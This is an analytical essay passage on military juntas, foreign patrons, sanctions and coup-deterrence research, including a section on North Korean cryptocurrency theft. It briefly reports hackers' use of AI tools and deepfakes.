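### The case for non-interference

Governments that keep dealing with a junta often cite the principle of non-interference, which forbids states to meddle in one another's internal affairs. ASEAN's charter, signed in 2007, contains the principle, and China has professed it since the 1950s. Its defenders argue that it protects weak states from strong ones, a serious concern in regions where outside powers sponsored coups and wars. They also say that contact with a junta keeps mediation and humanitarian aid possible.

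Critics of non-interference reply that maintaining normal relations after a coup favours whoever seized power, so it isn't neutral. That objection is strongest against arms sales and combat support. If Russia says that Niger's government invited its troops to fight, it assumes that the junta was entitled to speak for Niger. Non-interference is a better defence of Thailand's gas purchases from Myanmar, which began long before the 2021 coup there.

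ASEAN's members disagreed about how to apply non-interference to Myanmar. Thailand, Cambodia and the Philippines at first called the February 2021 coup an internal matter, while Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore wanted a stronger response. Plunkett and Tansey describe ASEAN as a "norm waverer" that both supporters and opponents of the anti-coup norm tried to win over. They doubt that ASEAN's commitments will become a lasting rule, because it made them under pressure and to protect its reputation.

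Later events fit that interpretation. In January 2022, three months after ASEAN barred the coup leader from its summit, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, visited him in Myanmar. Thailand invited the junta's foreign minister to informal talks in June 2023, but the foreign ministers of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore stayed away.

### Do patrons keep regimes alive?

Foreign sponsorship does not reliably keep autocrats in power. Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, examined all autocratic client regimes from 1946 to 2010. Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of regime collapse, but American, French and British sponsorship was not associated with survival. Casey's explanation is that the Soviet Union made its clients adopt effective measures to prevent coups, whereas Western patrons left their clients vulnerable to coups by their own armies.

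Part of the difference may come from the kinds of regime each patron supported. A communist party that had built its own army might have survived longer than a typical American client even without Soviet help. Still, Casey's explanation fits the Niger mutiny, where Russia's most valuable contribution was protection against other soldiers. His data end before Wagner arrived in Africa, so they do not show whether Africa Corps is as effective as Soviet advisers were.

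Tansey and colleagues find that an autocracy's links with other autocracies systematically affect how long it lasts. Those links include relationships well short of sponsorship.

The evidence on trade is also mixed. *Do China and Russia undermine Western sanctions?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2024) examines how American and European sanctions changed the targets' trade with third countries between 2002 and 2019, using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in trade with sanctioned countries against the change elsewhere. The paper found no evidence that Russia systematically undermined the sanctions. China's overall trade with the targets did not clearly rise, but its trade with them in raw materials and critical goods increased notably.

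These results are evidence against the claim that Russia and China rescue every country under Western sanctions. They are weaker evidence about juntas, because the study covers sanctions imposed for many reasons and trade figures leave out troops, loans and vetoes. The study period also ends before the 2022 sanctions on Russia. According to research published by the Cato Institute, countries that did not join those sanctions increased their exports of the restricted goods to Russia by 40 per cent, and Russia's total imports of those goods did not fall relative to its other imports. Few juntas govern a market as large as Russia's, so the same may not happen when they are sanctioned.

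### What patrons ask in return

Patrons rarely require a junta to hold a free election, but they do ask for other things.

| Patron and client | What the patron sought or obtained |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia and Egypt | Suppression of the Muslim Brotherhood; two Red Sea islands, which Egypt agreed in 2016 to hand over |
| United Arab Emirates and Egypt | Suppression of the Muslim Brotherhood; development rights on the Mediterranean coast in a $35 billion deal in 2024 |
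| Russia and the Sahel juntas | Political influence, arms sales and access to minerals |
| China and Myanmar | Security for its pipelines and a planned port; action against online fraud centres that target Chinese citizens |

A patron can also withdraw its support. Saudi Arabia's state oil company stopped fuel deliveries to Egypt for about five months from October 2016, the month Egypt voted in the Security Council for a Russian resolution on Syria that Saudi Arabia opposed. President Sisi denied any connection between the vote and the stoppage. In Myanmar, China pressed rebels to return the city of Lashio to the army in April 2025, eight months after they captured it. This helped the generals, but it also showed them how much they depended on China's influence over their enemies.

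Juntas can limit this dependence by having several patrons. In April 2024, the month Russian troops reached Niger, China's state oil company advanced Niger $400 million against future oil deliveries, at 7 per cent interest. In March 2025, Niger's junta was confident enough to expel three Chinese oil executives. It has fewer alternatives for its own protection. The Timbuktu Institute, a Senegalese research centre, wrote in an analysis quoted by the Los Angeles Times that the mutiny had shown that the regime's stability increasingly relies on Russia.

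The Sahel juntas have therefore exchanged one dependence for another, on terms that suit them better, because granting a mining concession doesn't threaten their hold on office as an election could. Beverly Ochieng of the consultancy Control Risks told the Los Angeles Times that Russia's security and economic deals depend heavily on the three countries' current leaders. Russia cannot be sure the deals would survive those leaders' fall, so it has a reason to defend them against the next coup.

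## Cryptocurrency and cyber theft as income for isolated regimes

A junta that has no patron, or dislikes its patron's terms, might look for income that foreign governments cannot block. Financial sanctions depend on banks. Most dollar payments between countries pass through American banks, which must refuse them if the sender or recipient is under sanctions. Cryptocurrency transfers do not need a bank. Each unit of cryptocurrency, called a token, is an entry in a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Whoever knows the secret key that controls a token can send it anywhere, often within minutes.

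Cryptocurrency lets a regime move money without a bank, but the regime must first earn, buy or steal it, and then find someone who will accept it for fuel, weapons or food. North Korea is the best-documented case. It is under heavier sanctions than any recent junta, although its government did not come to power in a coup.

### What North Korea has stolen

Until April 2024, a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council provided the main official figures on North Korean cyber theft. That March, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. It also reported one government's estimate that cyberattacks supplied about half of the country's foreign currency. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate.

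The United States and ten allies set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to report on the same sanctions. Its October 2025 report on cyber operations addressed the gap the panel had left, according to MLex's *North Korean cyber operations, IT worker activity laid out in monitoring report* (2025). The team has no UN mandate and relies on information from its members, who all support the sanctions. Its theft totals are nevertheless close to those of private analysts. WorldECR's *North Korea stole $2.84b in crypto over 21 months* (2025) reports that the team counted at least $1.19 billion stolen in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The analytics company Chainalysis counted $1.34 billion for 2024.

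Earlier annual totals for North Korean cryptocurrency theft varied widely. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* lists Chainalysis estimates of $29 million for 2017, $522 million for 2018, $1.65 billion for 2022 and $661 million for 2023.

The theft from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, made up most of the 2025 total. Hackers stole $1.4 billion from it in February according to the monitoring team, or about $1.5 billion according to the FBI. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) reports that the US State Department later put the year's thefts at more than $2 billion.

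On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within 20 minutes. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blames for the Bybit theft. Kim Jong Un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation", and in March the foreign ministry had dismissed similar claims as "absurd slander", according to Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026). Binance and several analysts agree with the FBI, though outsiders cannot check all its evidence.

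TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the country's thefts at $7.4 billion for 2026 up to 30 October, and $12.8 billion since 2017. TRM sells tracing software. The long-run totals are uncertain. TRM's figures imply about $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, but PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026) reports a Chainalysis total of $6.75 billion by then. The companies may attribute different thefts to North Korea or value the tokens differently.

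This income is also irregular. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of TRM's total, and the Binance theft alone for about 86 per cent of the 2026 figure. North Korean groups took $643 million in the first half of 2026, down from roughly $1.7 billion in the same months of 2025, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). A government that relied on such income to pay its army would need large savings for years when it stole little.

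### How much of the country's needs theft could meet

North Korea publishes few economic statistics. KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, put North Korea's imports at $2.34 billion in 2024. The United Nations estimated the country's output at $16.45 billion in 2023, according to Finance.ua. The table uses these two figures throughout, so it shows only the rough scale of the thefts.

| Period | Stolen | Compared with a year's imports | Compared with a year's output |
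|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.19 billion | 51% | 7% |
| 2025 | About $2 billion | 85% | 12% |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | 316% | 45% |
| 2026, less $2.7 billion frozen | $4.7 billion | 201% | 29% |

The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates North Korea's national income at about twice the UN figure, which would halve the percentages in the last column. KOTRA's import figure omits smuggling and North Korea's arms trade with Russia, so actual imports are higher and theft could cover a smaller share of them.

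North Korea also receives less than the reported value of what it steals. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) cites Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, who says that TraderTraitor usually sells stolen tokens at once to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. A freeze after the sale hurts the launderers first, although they will presumably pay less for the next batch if they expect another freeze.

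Some evidence suggests that North Korea can turn tokens into goods. The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) reports that the monitoring team found the country had used cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and weapons. Associated Press' *North Korea has stolen billions in cryptocurrency and tech firm salaries* reports that the team also concluded that officials organised the thefts and had North Koreans placed in remote technology jobs under false identities to finance nuclear weapons research. But the total value of goods bought with stolen tokens is unknown.

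Stolen money can spare North Korea from asking China for credit, but the regime still depends on China for supplies. China accounts for about 98 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade, so the money mostly helps if Chinese companies will sell to the regime and Chinese officials let the goods cross the border.

### What outsiders can freeze

Whether stolen cryptocurrency can be blocked depends on the type of token. A stablecoin is a token that a company issues and promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually dollars. The issuer can block particular tokens wherever they are. Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer that could do this.

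The thefts from Bybit and Binance show that stolen stablecoins can be easier to freeze than ether. The Bybit thieves took mainly ether, and two months later the exchange's chief executive said that only about 4 per cent of the money had been frozen. The funds stolen from Binance included large amounts of stablecoins. Tether, the largest stablecoin company, froze nearly $1.57 billion and its competitor Circle froze more than $800 million, according to Reuters' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026).

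By 12 November American authorities and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion. The US Justice Department had obtained court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of that, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil* (2026). A senior department official said this had halted about half of the theft, but $2.7 billion is closer to 43 per cent of the amount stolen.

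Getting the money back takes longer. Binance recovered its first $27.8 million in early December, less than half of one per cent of its loss. According to Jeong in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*, the stablecoin's issuer used a built-in control to move the tokens out of the hackers' wallet without their consent. Binance also has a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi, which gives it a legal basis to pursue the rest.

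The thieves may still have held much of the money that the authorities failed to freeze. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports an estimate by the analytics company Elliptic that $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft on 22 November. By that estimate, a little over $1 billion was neither frozen nor in those wallets.

Analysts can make such estimates because the blockchain is public. Anyone can watch tokens move between addresses, but not see who owns them. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI published a list of the hackers' addresses and urged companies to block transactions with them. The FBI also saw the hackers converting the stolen funds mainly into ether, which no issuer can freeze. Investigators can therefore trace much of the money without being able to stop it.

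Authorities have a better chance of intervening when somebody tries to exchange tokens for ordinary money. Exchanges that want American customers or bank accounts must answer to American regulators. Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking American sanctions and money-laundering laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Authorities can also pursue the go-betweens. The IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group* (2026) describes the June seizure of a computing account used by parts of a Cambodian conglomerate that allegedly helped criminals convert tokens into bank money. The US Treasury said in 2025 that the group had laundered at least $37 million from North Korean thefts.

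### AI's reported part in the thefts

Binance reported that the hackers broke into an employee's computer, then used one of the exchange's own AI tools to take over two other engineers' devices, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considered this new because experts more often worry about the AI that hackers bring with them. He also said the other steps in the attack did not require language models, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*.

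Claims about the hackers' own use of AI are less certain. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean groups use it to research targets and trick people into giving them access. Finance.ua says the Binance hackers used AI to imitate the company's managers. The Block's account of Binance's report also describes people posing as company executives, but does not mention AI at that stage.

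Hackers also used AI in FaceStealer, a separate North Korean campaign that stole more than $400 million over 18 months through fake video meetings. They sometimes used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, to pose as well-known figures in the industry. But the FBI found that most of the impersonations used recordings stolen from earlier victims, according to Coin Insider's *DOJ Moves on $1.2 Billion in Binance Hack Funds*. An FBI agent told Greig that it was unclear whether the campaign had contributed to the Binance theft.

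### Digital tokens in Russia, Iran and Venezuela

Other governments under sanctions have used cryptocurrency mainly to pay for trade. Russia legalised cryptocurrency payments for foreign trade in 2024. In early 2025 a company in Kyrgyzstan launched A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble, whose reserves were held at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under Western sanctions. Transfers of A7A5 reached tens of billions of dollars within months, but that total counts the same money each time it moves, so it is a poor measure of the trade the token paid for. The United States sanctioned the issuer in August 2025, and the European Union banned dealings in the token that October.

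Iran licenses companies to mine bitcoin, which means running computers that maintain the blockchain in return for new tokens. This converts cheap electricity into money that can be spent abroad. In August 2022 Iran announced its first official import order paid for in cryptocurrency, worth $10 million, a tiny amount for a country that imports tens of billions of dollars of goods a year. Elliptic estimated in January 2026 that Iran's central bank had also bought at least $507 million of Tether's dollar stablecoin. Holding tokens exposes Iran to theft and sabotage. In June 2025 hackers hostile to its government destroyed about $90 million belonging to Nobitex, the country's largest exchange.

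In 2018 Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela launched its own cryptocurrency, the petro, which it said was backed by oil reserves. The United States barred Americans from dealing in it within a month, few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it in January 2024. Venezuela's state oil company had more success with Tether's stablecoin, which buyers already used. But in 2023 prosecutors began arresting officials over billions of dollars in missing oil payments, some of which had passed through the government's cryptocurrency agency. Avoiding banks may have made it easier for insiders to steal the money.

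These cases suggest a trade-off. Many sellers accept dollar stablecoins, but the issuers can freeze them at the request of American authorities. A government can avoid that risk by issuing its own token, but must then persuade foreigners to accept it. Bitcoin has no issuer and is widely accepted, but its price changes quickly and most suppliers will eventually want to exchange it for ordinary money.

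### Coup-born governments

No government that took power in a coup is publicly known to have relied on cryptocurrency for a large part of its income or imports. In Myanmar, the army's opponents used it more than the army did. The central bank banned cryptocurrency in May 2020, before the coup, and the army kept the ban. In December 2021 the rival National Unity Government accepted Tether's stablecoin as an official currency, to raise and move money beyond the army's reach. The army may profit indirectly from cryptocurrency, because allied militias have sheltered online fraud centres that collect it from their victims. But gas exports and taxes are much better documented sources of the army's income.

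North Korea steals sums that would be enormous for a small junta. Its theft from Bybit was worth more than twice the debt payments that Niger missed under ECOWAS sanctions. But few juntas could copy North Korea, which has trained hackers for many years and has little legitimate foreign business left to lose. Stolen tokens would not have ended Mali's defaults in 2022, because the government owed its bondholders CFA francs. To pay them in tokens, Mali would have needed banks in neighbouring countries to accept cryptocurrency from a government under sanctions.

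## Whether foreign penalties deter coups

Russian troops or stolen cryptocurrency can help a junta withstand foreign penalties, but whether those penalties prevent coups is a separate question. Some researchers study whether rules against coups reduce the number of attempts, and others study whether hostile reactions abroad shorten the rule of coup leaders who succeed. Some research also suggests that sanctions against a sitting government can make a coup more likely.

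### Why deterrence is hard to measure

An officer who drops a plot because he fears sanctions has good reason never to mention it. Researchers therefore see almost none of the cases in which a threat worked. Suppose officers in 20 countries are considering a coup, and the threat of suspension and lost aid dissuades those in 12. The record will show only the eight coups that went ahead, so the threat will look useless even though it prevented the other 12.

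This selection effect also distorts studies of what happens after a coup. The eight officers who went ahead probably cared less about foreign penalties than the 12 who gave up, so a study of those eight would underestimate how much sanctions would influence a typical officer.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing the number of coup attempts in countries with and without a rule against coups. But governments choose which organisations to join. *Cooperation in the Shadow of Future Crisis* (Cottiero 2020) describes regional organisations as mutual insurance clubs, which are most valuable to leaders who expect to need their neighbours' help to stay in office. If coup-prone governments are the keenest to join, members will have many coups even if the rules deter some. The bias could also run the other way, because stable democracies risk little by accepting such a rule.

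Comparing the same countries before and after a rule was adopted does not isolate the rule's effect. The anti-coup norm spread while the Cold War was ending, incomes were rising and more countries were holding elections, and any of these changes could have reduced coups. The links between other factors and coups also changed over time. In Langer's data, internal armed conflict was associated with an annual coup risk 6.8 percentage points higher up to 1991, but with no clear difference afterwards.

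Coups are also rare. In Langer's data, they took place in 183 of 5,219 country-years (one country for one year), or 3.5 per cent. At that rate, Africa's 54 countries would have about 19 coups in a decade, and a rule that prevented a quarter of them would reduce the total to about 14. But a count of 19 can easily rise or fall by four by chance, so ten years of African data could not reliably show whether such a rule worked.

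### Do rules against coups reduce attempts?

Jacob Wobig studied "democracy clauses", the rules by which members of a regional organisation agree in advance to penalise a government that comes to power in a coup. He began this work in his dissertation, *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat* (2013). His question arose partly from the Honduran case, in which foreign pressure had not restored President Zelaya but might still have discouraged officers in other countries. In a 2015 article, Wobig reported fewer coup attempts in countries with such clauses. The clauses may have deterred coups, or the countries that adopted them may already have been becoming more stable.

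Successful coups in Africa became less frequent after the Lomé Declaration of July 2000, but the fall may be due to chance. Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d'état*, counted 88 successful military coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012, of which 63 came before 1990, 15 between 1990 and the declaration, and ten after it. The rate therefore fell from about 1.4 a year in the decade before Lomé to 0.8 a year afterwards. With numbers this small, chance would produce a fall this large about one time in ten even if the underlying rate had not changed.

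In *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014*, Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016) studied a longer period and used statistical controls, including the number of democracies nearby. They found a meaningful decline in African coup activity, larger than the decline they associated with the end of the Cold War, and interpreted it as evidence that the African Union deters coups. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a research institute of the US defence department, summarises the article more cautiously, concluding that regional organisations have "possibly deterred many more" coups by increasing the penalties for them.

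Powell, Lasley and Schiel expected the African Union to have less influence over countries where it lacked leverage, but its apparent effect was no weaker there. If plotters feared material losses, coups should have declined most where the Union and its partners could do the most damage. Perhaps officers care about condemnation itself, or perhaps they cannot tell beforehand how much harm a suspension will do. The decline may instead have had a different cause that affected the whole continent, such as faster economic growth after 2000.

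*Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (Rahman 2026) provides less direct evidence but uses a stronger method. It examines defence cooperation agreements, treaties under which two governments arrange training, joint exercises, arms purchases and similar routine work. Unlike alliances, these agreements don't commit the governments to fight for each other. Nearly a thousand are in force. Rahman argues that they discourage coups because the benefits go specifically to the army, and officers who overthrow the government may lose them.

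His data cover 160 countries from 1980 to 2010. Countries with at least one agreement had less than half the odds of a coup attempt of countries with none. Because coups are rare, this roughly halves the risk, for instance from 3.5 per cent a year to under 1.8 per cent. Further agreements reduced the risk by smaller amounts, with no clear additional effect beyond eight or ten.

Partner governments may avoid signing agreements with countries where they expect a coup, which would make the agreements look more protective than they are. Rahman tried to remove this bias by using the number of agreements that a country's neighbours had signed, giving closer neighbours more weight. This number helps predict whether the country itself will sign, but officers plotting at home are unlikely to influence it. He also compared coup attempts before and after countries signed their first agreement with attempts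 in countries that had not yet signed. Both methods supported the original result. However, regional peace or prosperity could still bias the first method by encouraging neighbours to sign agreements and also making coups less likely.

Rahman's findings do not show whether officers feared losing these benefits or simply had fewer grievances once they received them. If the fear of loss deters officers, the partner must be willing to withdraw its help after a coup, whereas contented officers would stay out of politics without any threat. Formal alliances had no consistent effect on coup attempts, which Rahman takes as evidence against the idea that fear of a powerful patron explains the result. His data end well before Russia began offering Sahel officers a replacement for Western military help.

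Some foreign military help may even make coups more likely. In *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap*, Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026) argue that American counterterrorism strategy in West Africa is increasing the risk. Members of an elite special-forces unit carried out the failed coup in Benin in December 2025, according to Journal of Democracy's *How the United States Is Raising the Risk of African Coups*. This does not necessarily contradict Rahman, because cooperation that benefits the whole army gives many officers a reason to protect the government, while help concentrated on one unit may give that unit the means to overthrow it.

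### Do hostile reactions shorten a junta's rule?

If foreign hostility reliably cut a junta's time in power, later plotters would have less to gain. In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) compared reactions to each coup with how long the new leader lasted. They used events data, which record individual statements and actions by governments, organisations and domestic groups. They describe the influence of international reactions on leaders' time in office as profound, especially when the reactions came from strong actors. Tentative evidence suggests that individual states had the greatest effect during the Cold War and international organisations had the greatest effect afterwards.

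Shannon, Thyne and colleagues found in *The International Community's Reaction to Coups* (2015) that outsiders reacted more often to coups against democracies, coups after the Cold War and coups in countries with extensive international ties. The juntas that faced hostility therefore differed from the others from the start. An officer who has removed an elected president may also face more opposition at home, and could fall early even without a foreign reaction.

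Foreign governments may also be quicker to condemn a leader who already looks likely to fall. The leaders of Burkina Faso's 2015 coup, for example, faced broad opposition at home as well as penalties from abroad. Thyne and colleagues partly address this problem by accounting for domestic reactions, but events data record only openly expressed opposition.

Measuring a leader's time in office also doesn't show whether he handed power to civilians or another officer overthrew him. Both outcomes make a coup less rewarding for the person who led it, but the anti-coup norm aims only at the first. And some juntas have survived the heaviest sanctions that ECOWAS has imposed. Mali's current junta has held power for more than five years and Niger's for more than three.

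### Do sanctions on a sitting government invite a coup?

Langer used data on 156 countries from 1972 to 2013 to test whether sanctions that leave a ruler short of money for his officers make a coup more likely. He used a panel logit model, which estimates how the chance of a coup in a given country and year changes with sanctions and other conditions. He used sanctions from the previous year so that the coup could not have caused them.

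The table shows how much the annual chance of a coup changed when a country was under American or European sanctions. The political controls are the level of democracy, respect for human rights and armed conflict.

| Langer's estimates, in percentage points | All coups | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–2013, without political controls | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 1972–2013, with political controls | +0.4 (not significant) | +1.1 (weakly significant) |
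| 1972–1991, with political controls | −2.7 (not significant) | −1.4 (not significant) |
| 1992–2013, with political controls | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| 1992–2013, non-democracies only | +3.6 | +4.1 |

An increase of 1.7 percentage points is large when the average risk is about 3.5 per cent a year. But the result depends on the period. Across all years, the effect on coups is too small to distinguish from chance once Langer controls for political conditions. He argues that the true effect lies between the estimates with and without those controls. For example, if an internal conflict leads to sanctions that then make a coup more likely, the model with controls attributes the added risk to the conflict.

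The timing supports a causal interpretation. The increase began at about 4.2 points and shrank by about 0.7 points a year, so it would disappear after roughly six years. Earlier research found that the economic damage from sanctions is also greatest in the first year. The effect was strongest under personalist regimes, where a ruler depends on a small circle of supporters whom he must keep paying. When Langer left these regimes out, the effect on coups after the Cold War was no longer significant.

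Reverse causation remains a concern. Western governments often impose sanctions in response to a coup, a pattern that *Not all dictators are equal* (von Soest and Wahman, 2015) examines, and a country that has just had a coup is more likely to have another. Langer includes earlier coups in his model and finds no unusual rise in coup risk during the three years before sanctions began. The three-year comparison would miss a coup in the same year as the sanctions it provoked, so some of the coup risk he attributes to sanctions could come from the turmoil that led to them.

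*International Sanctions and Coups d'État*, Langer's later version, extends the data to 158 countries from 1971 to 2019. It also makes the comparison fairer by giving more weight to unsanctioned countries that resemble the sanctioned ones. The average increase hardly changed, at 1.7 to 1.9 points, but the estimate for the first year after sanctions rose to about 7.8 points. Personalist and military regimes accounted for much of the effect. The result for military regimes, which is the most relevant one for juntas, is new, since leaving them out had made little difference in the earlier version.

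Kiyani, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Sanctions and Civil–Military Relations in Target Countries*, also used data from many countries over time, but found that sanctions played only a limited role in coup attempts. They argue that a leader under sanctions will spend his remaining money on meeting the army's demands. The army gains influence over political decisions and civilian control weakens, but officers who are getting much of what they want have less reason to seize power.

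These findings may be compatible if rulers differ in how well they can protect the army's share. A government with other income or strong institutions could keep its officers content, while a personalist ruler short of money could not. An average across all countries would then show little effect. Peksen (2021), reviewing earlier research, reported that among autocrats, sanctions threatened only personalist rulers. But he also reported that sanctions endangered elected leaders, whereas Langer found larger effects in non-democracies after the Cold War. Studies of political survival count election defeats, which studies of coups leave out.

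Langer's figures provide little evidence about UN sanctions, because only five coups in his data took place under them. The figures also cover sanctions imposed for many purposes. Some were meant to destabilise the government, so a coup may have been close to what the sanctioning governments wanted. When Langer excluded these sanctions, the estimated effect after the Cold War fell from 1.7 to 1.4 points.

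### Threatened and imposed penalties

A rule against coups can deter officers even if sanctions, once imposed, encourage another coup. The threat of a penalty makes a successful coup less valuable to a plotter without affecting his current position. Once a penalty is in force, his current position is worse, so he has less to lose by attempting a coup.

The example from the payoff model shows how a threatened penalty can deter one officer but not another. Success is worth 10, failure −8 and the status quo 0, and a threatened penalty of 4 reduces the value of success to 6. A cautious officer with an even chance of success expects 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1, so he does not attempt a coup. A bolder colleague with a 70 per cent chance expects 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.8, so he goes ahead, takes power and is sanctioned.

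The cautious officer now serves under a government that cannot pay for promotions or equipment, so his payoff from the status quo has fallen from 0 to −2. His expected payoff from a coup of his own is still −1, even if he assumes that the sanctions will continue, so he acts. He has even more to gain if foreign governments suggest that they would lift the sanctions for a new leader. They can reduce this danger by making relief conditional on a return to civilian government, so that replacing one officer with another does not end the sanctions.

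Recent African cases provide little support for this second step. ECOWAS had lifted its first round of sanctions on Mali seven months before Colonel Goïta arrested the country's interim leaders in May 2021. Niger's soldiers mutinied in August 2026, two and a half years after ECOWAS ended most of its measures. Burkina Faso fits better, because its second coup of 2022 came seven months after the United States cut off aid. But ECOWAS had not imposed an economic embargo there, and the officers behind the second coup blamed the first junta for losing ground to jihadists.

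### The coup wave since 2020

By September 2017, Africa was in its longest period without a coup since decolonisation, according to research cited by ACCORD. The table shows coups since 2020, counting only overthrows by people within the state. It includes only the best-known failed attempts, because governments announce plots that outsiders cannot verify.

| Year | Successful coups in Africa | Best-known failed attempts |
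|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 (Mali) | None |
| 2021 | 3 (Mali, Guinea, Sudan) | Niger, Sudan |
| 2022 | 2 (both in Burkina Faso) | Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe |
| 2023 | 2 (Niger, Gabon) | Sierra Leone |
| 2024 | 0 | Democratic Republic of Congo, if an exile's attack counts |
| 2025 | 2 (Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau) | Benin |
| 2026, to the start of December | 0 | Niger, if the August mutiny was an attempted coup |

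Outside Africa, the most important successful coup of these years was Myanmar's in February 2021.

The totals depend on how a coup is defined. Adding Chad's military takeover would raise the 2021 figure to four. The University of Maryland's *Africa's Coups and the Role of External Actors* also includes Tunisia, where an elected president suspended parliament, and arguably Algeria and Burundi. That makes up to eight coups in about two years, twice the table's total for 2020 and 2021.

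There have been ten successful coups in the nearly seven years since the start of 2020, or about 1.4 a year, the same rate as in the decade before the Lomé Declaration. Between 2013 and 2019 there were four: Egypt in 2013, Burkina Faso in 2014, Zimbabwe in 2017 and Sudan in 2019. If the rate had been constant since 2013, chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about one time in eleven. A coincidence is more likely than that figure suggests, because people chose 2020 as the start of the wave after seeing the coups.

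Souaré (2009), in *The AU and the challenge of unconstitutional changes of government in Africa*, noted that analysts were already describing a "resurgence" of coups after officers took power in Mauritania, Guinea and Madagascar within eight months. The record lull came only a few years later. Neither a cluster of coups nor a quiet period therefore proves whether the rules work.

### Weaker enforcement or stronger domestic causes

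Some critics blame weaker enforcement, saying that officers have learned to discount the threat of penalties. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* argues that the African Union has weakened the deterrent effect of sanctions by being lenient towards Chad's generals and towards presidents who changed constitutions to stay in office. An article in War on the Rocks, an American security publication, makes a similar complaint about Washington's delay over Niger.

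In *Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d'État* (2025), Hosoi examines incidents since 2007 and finds the African Union more systematic in its sanctions than its critics assume. The Union rarely penalised what he calls "non-pure military coups", and it lifted sanctions only after a civilian-led transition or an election. Sudan fits this pattern. The Union suspended it in June 2019, after soldiers had removed President Omar al-Bashir and then killed protesters, and readmitted it that September once civilians had joined the government.

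However, consistent enforcement does not guarantee deterrence. If officers can predict that the Union will spare a coup with enough civilian involvement, or forgive one after an election, they can plan accordingly. Hosoi's findings undermine the claim that the Union's decisions are arbitrary, but they do not show whether its penalties are too easy to escape.

The order of events also counts against weaker enforcement as the main cause of the wave of coups. Chad's takeover and the American delay over Niger both came after the wave had begun. Mali's officers could have been encouraged in August 2020 by the African Union's readmission of Egypt under its coup leader in 2014 or its acceptance of Mugabe's resignation in 2017, but those precedents had not produced a wave by themselves. Enforcement then became much tougher. ECOWAS imposed its embargo on Mali in January 2022, and soldiers in Burkina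 Faso took power two weeks later. Gabon's officers seized power a month after ECOWAS had closed Niger's borders and threatened to invade, although Gabon belongs to a different regional bloc. No coup succeeded in 2024, the year ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger.

Half of the ten successful coups took place in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, where the armies were suffering heavy losses to jihadist insurgents. If a general weakening of the norm had caused the wave, coups should have spread widely among countries under the same rules. Domestic crises also preceded most of the others. Guinea's president had extended his rule, Gabon's had just claimed victory in a disputed election, and Madagascar's was facing mass protests. In Sudan, soldiers and civilians were struggling for control of the transition, and Guinea-Bissau was waiting for an election result.

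This pattern is evidence for domestic causes, but it does not show that foreign penalties have no effect. Similar crises in other countries may have passed without a coup because officers feared those penalties, and such cases are the hardest to find. Both explanations can also be true. Insurgency and public anger make a coup more likely to succeed and make the status quo worse for officers who might otherwise wait. Deterring them then takes a larger penalty, so a threat that was enough in a calmer year can fail even if outsiders enforce it just as firmly.

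## Why these constraints barely reach great powers

Most of the evidence on whether penalties deter coups comes from small or poor states that need foreign aid, loans or a neighbour's ports. None of the African countries where coups have succeeded since 2020 has a veto at the United Nations, a currency that other governments hold in reserve, or nuclear weapons. Their experience is a poor guide to what would follow a seizure of power in Russia, or in the United States or China, where companies develop nearly all of the most advanced AI.

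It is harder to show that foreign penalties would fail against a great power, because no coup has succeeded in a permanent member of the Security Council since the anti-coup norm emerged around 1990. The closest case, the Soviet attempt of August 1991, collapsed within three days. The other evidence is indirect and comes from a massacre, a self-coup and an invasion.

### How much outsiders control

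The payoff model shows why dependence matters. In the earlier example, success was worth 10 to the plotter, who would give up only if penalties removed more than a fifth of that value.

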